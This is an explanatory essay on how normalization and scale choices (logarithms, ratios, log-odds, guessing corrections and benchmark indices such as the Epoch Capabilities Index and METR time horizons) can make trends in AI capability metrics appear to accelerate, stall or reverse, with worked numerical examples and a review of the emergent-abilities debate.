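# How normalization choices create or hide trends in AI capability and safety metrics

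## What normalization does to a trend

Researchers, companies and governments track AI progress with numbers such as test scores, hours of work completed, dollars spent and failures counted. A raw number seldom means much alone. To say whether AI is speeding up, slowing down or becoming safer, people have to normalize the number by dividing it by something, comparing it with a reference or changing its scale. Normalization can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one, or a rise into a fall, without any change in the underlying data.

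### The same models on two scales

Two widely quoted measures of AI capability show how normalization affects a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) into one scale. The 50% time horizon, which the evaluation group METR tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Plotted against model release date, the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon stays almost flat for years and then rises steeply.

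Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these are essentially one picture with a transformed vertical axis. Some arithmetic makes the point concrete. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists three OpenAI models: GPT-4 at 125.7 (March 2023), o1 at 140.8 (December 2024) and GPT-5 at 150 (August 2025). METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 137 minutes. Working backwards at 5 points per doubling gives o1 about 38 minutes and GPT-4 just under 5. (These two are conversions, not METR's measurements.)

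The index rose 15 points from GPT-4 to o1 and 9 points from o1 to GPT-5. Measured in minutes, the second step was about three times as large as the first, 99 minutes against 34. Per month, progress after o1 was 1.7 times as fast as before on the index and 8 times as fast in minutes.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, offers some evidence that one measure is a transformation of the other. It plots the logarithm of the time horizon against the version of the ECI that the AI company Anthropic computes for its own models, and a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two measures that rise with every release will line up fairly well. Lewis found stronger evidence in METR's own data. If the chart shows the raw share of METR's tasks that each model completed instead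 of the time horizon, the steep curve flattens into straight segments, and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score.

Most, but not all, of the visual difference between the two charts comes from the axis. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. If the charts showed exactly the same trend on different axes, their slopes would change on the same date.

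### The operations, and the parts of a trend claim

Normalization covers three operations. Write x for the original measurement and y for the number that ends up on the chart.

- Dividing: y = x / d, where d is the denominator. Failures per thousand attempts is an example.
- Comparing with a baseline: y = x − b or y = x / b, where b is a reference such as human performance, an earlier model or a past trend.
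- Transforming the scale: y = g(x), where g is some function. Taking the logarithm of a time horizon is the commonest case.

A claim about a trend also has five parts: the quantity measured, the unit (the scale after any normalization), the population of models, the period, and the curve that the points are said to follow. If any part is missing, the claim is hard to check.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) states all of these choices. For one of its four metrics, the quantity is METR's 50% time horizon and the unit is the natural logarithm. By default, the population is the models that beat every earlier release on that metric, and the period for the main comparison starts in 2023. Epoch tried eight curves. On three of the four metrics, a pair of straight lines did best, one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for the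 rest. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. On the fourth metric, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best.

Whether a trend is accelerating depends on the unit. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, so it counts as constant speed. When Epoch finds acceleration in the logarithm of time horizons, it has found that the horizons, measured in hours, are growing faster than exponentially. Someone who plots the hours directly can also correctly call ordinary exponential growth "acceleration", and will find it in every year of the series.

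The same care applies to a claim from November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), reports its central conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI has also roughly doubled since October 2025.

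"Twice as fast" compares progress with a past trend, but what it means depends on the unit. Suppose the earlier rate was 10 ECI points a year and the new one is 20. At 5 points per doubling of time horizons, they used to grow fourfold in a year and now grow sixteenfold. "Twice as fast" and "from fourfold to sixteenfold" describe the same change but leave different impressions. Outsiders can't fully redo the comparison in a unit they choose, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

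### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale a number is on determines which arithmetic is meaningful. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed the usual classification in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, so differences can be compared. A ratio scale adds a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

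Temperature can illustrate each type of scale. "Cold, warm, hot" is an ordinal scale. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale: going from 20 to 30 degrees is half the increase of going from 100 to 120, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the two increases are 18 and 36 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which no longer differ by a factor of two. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and on it 20 °C is only about 3.5% above 10 °C.

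Exam marks are harder to classify because their scale type depends on what the reader wants them to measure. As a count of correct answers, they form a ratio scale, so six correct out of ten is 50% more than four. As a measure of mathematical ability, they are closer to ordinal. Lewis points out that nobody would call a pupil who got six right 50% better at mathematics than one who got four. Marks are connected to ability by two links, one from the mark to whatever the test measures and another from that to what people care about. Loose links are enough to preserve order, at least on average, but preserving sizes requires extremely tight links, as they nearly are between a 100-metre time and running speed.

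Benchmarks have the same problem as the exam. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, uses the example of FrontierMath, which then had 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means the model solved 60 more problems. It may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 fairly similar problems all needed. The score is the same either way, so the only way to tell is to look at the problems.

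A pure ranking cannot support a claim about the speed of progress. Lewis imagines a company holding a much stronger model in reserve. If the company releases it in one step, the top rank rises by one. If it reaches the same model through a hundred small upgrades, releasing each one, the top rank rises by a hundred over the same months, and the chart appears to show an unprecedented burst of progress.

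### What survives a change of scale

An order-preserving transformation is a function g for which a larger x always gives a larger g(x). It keeps every ranking but may widen some gaps and narrow others. If a measure is only ordinal, any such transformation of it is as legitimate as the original, so a conclusion is safe only if it holds under all of them.

The table shows four invented models, A to D, released a year apart, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. The last column gives each model's success rate on one-hour tasks, calculated as h / (h + 1), the simplest form of METR's success curve, where h is the model's time horizon in hours.

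| Model | Release | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since A | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B | Year 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| C | Year 2 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| D | Year 3 | 8 | 3 | 89% |

The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, which is one doubling each year. In success rate, the gains are 17, 13 and 9 percentage points. Progress across the same four models therefore speeds up in hours, holds steady in doublings and slows down in success rate, and every column is correct.

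| Reading of the trend | Does every order-preserving transformation keep it? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the models | Yes | D, C, B, A in every column |
| Date a released model first reaches a level | Yes | C reaches 4 hours, 2 doublings and 80% on the same day |
| Lag in months between two developers | Yes | A rival that matches B eight months after B's release is eight months behind in every column |
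| Size of a gap | No | C to D is more than B to C in hours, the same in doublings, less in success rate |
| Ratio of two models | No | D has 2 times C's hours, 1.5 times its doublings, 1.1 times its success rate |
| Acceleration | No | Speeding up, steady or slowing |

The dates and lags in the table are independent of the scale only when they come from actual releases. If an analyst reads them off a line drawn between the points, they depend on the scale. For example, a straight line from B to C puts the date this series passed 3 hours at 6 months after B when plotted in hours, 7 months after in doublings and 7½ months after in success rate.

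Calculus shows where the acceleration comes from. If y = g(x) and x changes over time t, then

dy/dt = g′(x) · dx/dt

d²y/dt² = g′(x) · d²x/dt² + g″(x) · (dx/dt)²

If g is smooth and its slope g′ is positive, the first line shows that y improves whenever x does. The second line has an extra term containing g″, which measures how much g bends. Even if x rises at a constant rate, y accelerates where g bends upward and decelerates where it bends downward.

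When g is a straight line, y = a + bx with b above zero, the extra term disappears, and relative gaps and relative speeds stay the same. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example. Another is Epoch's choice to set the ECI at 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 under an earlier convention, but the change of scale doesn't affect whether the index shows progress speeding up.

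### Dividing by something that changes

Division by a constant is a change of unit, as when minutes become hours. Division by a quantity that moves over time is a different matter, because the result combines two trends:

growth factor of the ratio = growth factor of the numerator ÷ growth factor of the denominator

Suppose a chatbot's operator logs 200 harmful answers in one year and 600 in the next, while conversations grow from 1 million to 6 million. The count of harmful answers triples, but the rate falls from 200 to 100 per million conversations. A hospital that treats the people harmed needs the count, and a person deciding whether to start a conversation needs the rate. The two measure different things, so the rate is not a corrected version of the count. Dividing by conversations also reverses the order of the years, which no order-preserving transformation can do, so nothing in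 the table above guarantees that a conclusion will survive this kind of normalization.

A ratio also doesn't show whether its numerator or its denominator changed. If a model's score stays flat while its price halves, score per dollar doubles, just as it would if the score had doubled at a constant price. Scores reported relative to a human baseline have the same problem. A model that scores 60 against a human average of 80 is at 75% of human performance, but if the next study recruits people who average 90, the same model with the same score drops to 67%.

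### Whether a true scale exists

Lewis makes the broader claim that no existing measure is an interval scale of AI capability itself, so the choice of measure matters more than it would if one were known to be right. The ECI comes closest in form, but the size of its units depends on an assumption about the curve that links ability to scores, and other assumptions would space the models differently.

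Time horizons seem more promising because an hour is a fixed unit, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* lists them among the natural units it considers more reliable. Lewis replies with the example of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. If capability is proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute gain from this single version update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. One can accept that conclusion by arguing that intuition compresses differences in ability the way the ear compresses differences in loudness. Lewis allows for this, but then a model could be a hundred times better than the average physicist and still be nowhere near discovering general relativity.

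Lewis accepts that people can often rank large gaps as well as the items themselves. For example, the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, even though democracy has no unit. Lewis also leaves open the possibility of a proper scale one day. Early thermometers used liquids that expanded slightly unevenly, and physicists reached a real temperature scale by correcting instruments and theory against each other. But they had freezing and boiling points as references, and AI has few comparable fixed points.

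The best reply is that a scale can serve a stated purpose without being the true one. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the ECI, but warns that other things people care about need not increase linearly with it. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a member of Epoch's team recommended the index for tracking the general pace of progress and acknowledged that time horizons have a more concrete meaning. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* defended even percentage scores because exams sort people into jobs passably well. Another commenter asked whether a scale adjusted to make past progress look linear might still predict future progress. This can be tested, and Epoch AI tests its own curves by fitting them to earlier models and scoring their predictions for later ones.

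The reply seems right, but it limits what anyone can claim. Readers can check and use the claim that time horizons on METR's software tasks have grown exponentially, but the broader claim that AI is getting exponentially better requires the scale that Lewis says nobody has.

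## Choosing a scale for test scores: accuracy, error rate or log-odds

Most claims about AI capability start with a benchmark score, which can be charted in several ways. A model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 95%, an error rate of 5% and odds of 19 to 1. Models rank in the same order on all three scales, but progress can appear to slow on one and not on another.

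If s is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, then:

- accuracy = s
- error rate = 1 − s
- odds = s / (1 − s)
- log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s)), where ln is the natural logarithm

Log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, with no upper or lower limit. The table applies the formulas to an invented series of models that score 50, 80, 95 and 99% in successive years.

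| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Errors fall by a factor of | Odds | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 50% | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 80% | 30 | 20% | 2.5 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 95% | 15 | 5% | 4 | 19 | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 99% | 4 | 1% | 5 | 99 | 4.60 | 1.65 |

Accuracy has almost stopped rising, but progress measured by the error rate is speeding up, because errors fall by a larger factor each year. Log-odds are rising at a nearly steady pace, with a slight acceleration.

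### What each scale is good for

Accuracy is a suitable scale for measuring how much work a model completes. If every right answer saves a clerk ten minutes and a wrong one wastes no time, the rise from 50 to 80% saves 7.5 times as much time as the rise from 95 to 99%. Accuracy is less suitable for measuring how fast models are improving, because it has a ceiling effect. Scores can't pass 100%, so any series that keeps rising has to flatten. Accuracy also has a floor effect, because two models that both score zero may differ greatly in how close they are to a first correct answer.

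The error rate is more useful when people have to find and repair mistakes, or when one mistake spoils a long job. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the second case. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t, so the longest job it can complete half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. If the accuracies in the table were success rates on single steps, the four models could manage about 1, 3, 14 and 69 steps. The last 4 points of accuracy look like a stall, but they would let a model complete jobs five times as long.

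Real models' accuracy per step isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Most were nearly perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in that comparison fell below 50% within 15 turns. One cause was that models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes, though recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

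The error rate is a poor measure of improvement when accuracy is low. If accuracy rises from 1% to 10%, successes become ten times as common, but the error rate only falls from 99% to 90%.

Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, so going from 1% to 10% and going from 90% to 99% are both gains of 2.40. This makes them useful for comparing gains at different accuracy levels, and item response models, which estimate ability from many test answers, commonly use them. But equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability only if accuracy follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as ability grows. A test made of 90 routine questions and 10 research problems would break that assumption. A steadily improving model would climb to 90% and stay there for a long time, so its log-odds would stall along with its accuracy.

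### Guessing raises the floor

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing and guesses will score about 25%. The usual correction rescales the scores so that chance becomes zero:

corrected score = (s − g) / (1 − g), where g is the score expected from guessing.

Suppose three successive models score 30, 40 and 50% on such a test. Their corrected scores are 6.7, 20 and 33.3%. The correction is linear, so the two gains in accuracy are still equal. In log-odds, the gains are 0.44 and 0.41 without the correction, which looks steady, but 1.25 and 0.69 with it, which looks like a sharp slowdown.

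The formula assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. Some models do worse than that. Epoch AI notes that a model can score below chance on the science test GPQA Diamond if it fails to give its answer in the required format, because it then gets no points for the question. When Epoch AI built its index from WeirdML V2, it used a version of the correction that turns negative results into zero and also allows for a maximum below 100%:

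corrected score = max(0, (s − g) / (m − g)), where m is the highest attainable score.

### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

A perfect model will lose points on a question whose official answer is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such questions in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model missed. In 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found 26 that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken, and one with the wrong official answer. The true number may be higher, since their method can't catch a bad question if every model gives the official answer.

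A few such faults can change the shape of a trend. Suppose 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, so that each model scores only 96% of its true accuracy. The models in the first table would then score 48, 76.8, 91.2 and 95.0%. Their gains in log-odds would change from 1.39, 1.56 and 1.65, a slight acceleration, to 1.28, 1.14 and 0.61, a marked slowdown.

Newer tests also contain errors. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI's corrections to the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

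Vendrow and colleagues attribute more than half of model failures to faulty questions on most of the benchmarks they checked, but real failures remained after the cleaning. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested in January 2025 could not work out that "it" was the coffee. They report the number of errors instead of the accuracy to make such failures easier to see.

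### Small counts make the ends unstable

On a test of 200 questions, going from 100 right answers to 101 adds 0.02 to the log-odds. Going from 198 to 199 adds 0.70, or 35 times as much. Going from 199 to 200 adds an infinite amount, because the formula then divides by zero wrong answers. The steps are equally large near a score of zero.

The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to stray by luck in the choice of questions, is approximately

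- √(s(1 − s) / n) for accuracy
- 1 / √(n s(1 − s)) for log-odds

where n is the number of questions. With 200 questions, moving from a score of 50% to one of 99% shrinks the standard error of accuracy from 3.5 points to 0.7, but raises that of log-odds from 0.14 to 0.71. A common repair for perfect scores is to add half a question to both the right and the wrong answers. A perfect score then has log-odds of 5.99 on a 200-question test and 7.60 on a 1,000-question test, so the value depends on the length of the test as well as on the model.

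*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of uncertainty to define saturation. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied far below that level, it calls this stagnation, since a new kind of model may separate the scores again. The paper found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks.

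To keep very large benchmarks from looking too precise, they used the square root of n in the formula instead of n. When they checked the results using n, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category (there are five).

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Floor effects were central to an argument that began in 2022 over whether large language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In their examples, scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training reached about 2 × 10²² computing operations. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings,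 models stayed at chance until Google's PaLM, which was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict new ones, including dangerous ones, by extending the trend from smaller models.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and so on, which gives

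accuracy on the whole answer ≈ p^L

The expected number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table shows both measures for an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Whole answer right (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

p rises by the same amount in each row, but the first step adds 5 points to the whole-answer score and the last adds 26. Longer answers bend the curve more. A short test hides the start of the curve, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually get none of 100 questions right and so appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but treating them as independent gives curves much like the published ones.

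"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only fully correct answers counted, the models appeared to acquire the skill suddenly on problems with four- or five-digit answers. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed changing, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing metric.

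For other models, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible emergence. In a hand-labelled list of claimed cases, more than 92% used one of two methods: exact match with the right answer, or credit only when the model's top choice is correct. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on several multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

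Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. A family of small image-compressing networks improved smoothly as the networks grew, but a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was improving even while the scores were flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that scoring only the top choice also imposes a threshold, but they do not claim that real emergence is impossible.

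### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Later work found jumps that a change of scoring does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text, instead of model size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam sets, MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when the researchers scored models by the probability assigned to the correct option.

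Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in Brier score before the threshold didn't reflect any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), while one that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. This weakens the LaMDA evidence, since a smooth Brier curve doesn't prove that knowledge is growing smoothly. The loss threshold of 2.2 is not a general constant, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

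Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add long numbers, varying only the random starting point within each size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle numbers longer than those in training and one that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

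The same split appeared in 80 partly reset copies of a small Qwen2.5 model on MMLU. One group scored near zero because it had not learned the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at chance or better. This evidence reflects the ability to follow a format more than it reflects knowledge.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tracked p, the probability of the correct next token, during the training of small Pythia models. On tasks such as repeating a sequence, p stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, they recovered most of the missing performance. *Evidence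 of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures.

Real jumps therefore do happen, at least for narrow skills in small models. This doesn't show that every jump reported in 2022 was real, and it leaves open how often large models behave the same way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests checking whether a newly claimed jump survives a different scoring rule, subset of questions and prompt, and looking for a mechanism inside the model.

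A sudden jump in score on one all-or-nothing test is weak evidence that AI progress in general has sped up. The jump may still matter in practice, because a bank that needs all ten digits of an account number to be right gets little use from a model that usually gets eight right.

### A saturated test: GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says the company no longer runs the test on new models.

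The last few GPQA Diamond scores make a good test case. On the site There's AI For That, the page *GPQA Diamond* collects developers' own results. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 93.2% in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 94.4% in March 2026. LLM Reference, which relays Epoch AI's data, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The table converts the three dated scores into monthly rates.

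| Scale | December to March, per month | March to October, per month | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, points gained | 0.43 | 0.27 | −37% |
| Error rate, percentage fall | 6.8% | 5.9% | −13% |
| Log-odds gained, if the maximum is 100% | 0.075 | 0.063 | −15% |
| Log-odds gained, if the maximum is 98% | 0.109 | 0.114 | +5% |
| Log-odds gained, if the maximum is 97% | 0.142 | 0.204 | +43% |

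Progress slowed by more than a third when measured in accuracy, but most of that slowdown disappears in log-odds. If four of the 198 questions are unanswerable, which makes the maximum score 98%, there is no slowdown in log-odds. If six are unanswerable, progress in log-odds accelerates strongly. Correcting for guessing makes almost no difference at scores this close to the maximum.

Nobody knows the right maximum. The benchmark directory labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, but models now score above 92%, so either the estimate is too high or models match the official answer on some of the invalid questions. The two gains in the table are also only about two questions and then four, and a 94.4% score on this test has a standard error of 1.6 points, so there is too little data to choose between the rows.

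## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, so measuring a long-run trend requires combining several of them. The simplest way is to average their scores. The test with the largest numbers dominates a raw average, so an analyst may first divide each score by a reference model's score on the same test. Which model ranks highest can then depend on the choice of reference model.

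Suppose model A scores 10 and 40 on two tests, and model B scores 20 and 20. Dividing B's scores by A's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% better. Dividing A's scores by B's gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so A looks 25% better.

*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) described this problem in comparisons of computer speed. It recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios and takes the nth root. Here the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 with either reference, so the two models tie.

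The same trap can bend a trend. The table shows three invented models, released a year apart.

| Year | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average ratio to the first model | Average ratio to the last model | Geometric mean of ratios to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 72 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.83 |

Progress speeds up when measured against the first model, with gains of 0.90 and then 1.10, but slows down when measured against the last, with gains of 0.325 and then 0.30. The geometric mean gives nearly equal gains, and changing the reference model would multiply both by the same number.

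The geometric mean can still rank models differently depending on whether it is applied to scores or error rates. Suppose model A scores 10% and 40% on two tests, and model B scores 20% on both. The geometric mean of the scores is 20% for each model, so they tie. But the geometric mean of the error rates is 73.5% for A (from 90% and 60%) and 80% for B, which puts A ahead. The method also fails if any score is zero, and it needs every model to have taken every test.

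### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

In practice, most models have taken only a few of the available tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete grid would contain. They filled the gap with a method similar to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

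expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination, which Epoch calls the slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula can also be written as

log-odds of the expected score = α(C − D)

So each benchmark is a straight line in log-odds, and α says how steep the line is. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

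| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and discrimination together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores, since none of the three can be observed directly. The tests can be put on a common scale because some models have scores on more than one of them.

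For example, suppose an old test has a discrimination of 0.1, and models P and Q score 73% and 88% on it. Those scores have log-odds of about 1 and 2, so Q is 1 / 0.1 = 10 points more capable than P. On a new test, P and Q score 2% and 12%, which have log-odds of about −4 and −2. The same 10-point capability gap now produces a log-odds difference of 2, so the new test has a discrimination of 2 / 10 = 0.2.

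A later model, R, took only the new test and scored 50%, which is 0 in log-odds. That puts it 2 / 0.2 = 10 points above Q. An analyst who had no shared results and assumed that the new test was only as sharp as the old one would have put R 20 points above Q, making progress from Q to R look twice as fast.

The real calculation also allows for noise in the scores and produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for things like guessing. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the nearly straight rise of the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

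### What the anchors change

The formula depends on capability only through α(C − D). Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a point is.

Epoch sets the zero and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

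Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 doesn't affect the shape of the trend. In Ho and colleagues' original units, the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65. They found that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, which converts to about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year on the new scale. The second rate is nearly twice the first on both scales.

New data can change the shape of the trend, however, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together. o1 scored 140.8 in an earlier version of the index and 142.7 with the data Epoch AI used in September 2026. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, so the step from o1 to GPT-5 shrank from 9.2 points to 7.3, although neither model had changed. Comparisons of rates of progress therefore need scores from a single version.

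### Did progress speed up in 2024, or did the tests change?

The index's best-known result is that progress sped up in 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024.

Lewis argues that part of this speed-up may come from the tests. The argument starts with how the logistic curve spaces scores. On a test with a discrimination of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The data don't clearly favor this curve, since Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well.

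Lewis thinks that the choice of curve has little effect on the long-run trend by itself. This seems right, because most models have some scores in the middle range, where the two curves nearly agree. The choice matters more when combined with two changes in the benchmarks. Those released from 2024 onwards discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, and were released at about the same time as the models that were best at those tasks.

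The same improvement in a model raises its score more on a sharper test. If the index doesn't fully adjust for this, it will record the extra rise as faster progress. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

#### What shared results can correct

Sharper tests don't create a false speed-up if Epoch estimates their discrimination correctly. In the example above, P and Q's results showed that the new test was twice as sharp, and the calculation accounted for this.

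The estimates may be too close together, though, because the original paper's method penalizes large parameter values. This makes the results more stable but also compresses the differences between benchmarks. Lewis reports that without the penalty, newer benchmarks are about twice as sharp as older ones, instead of 1.5 times as sharp.

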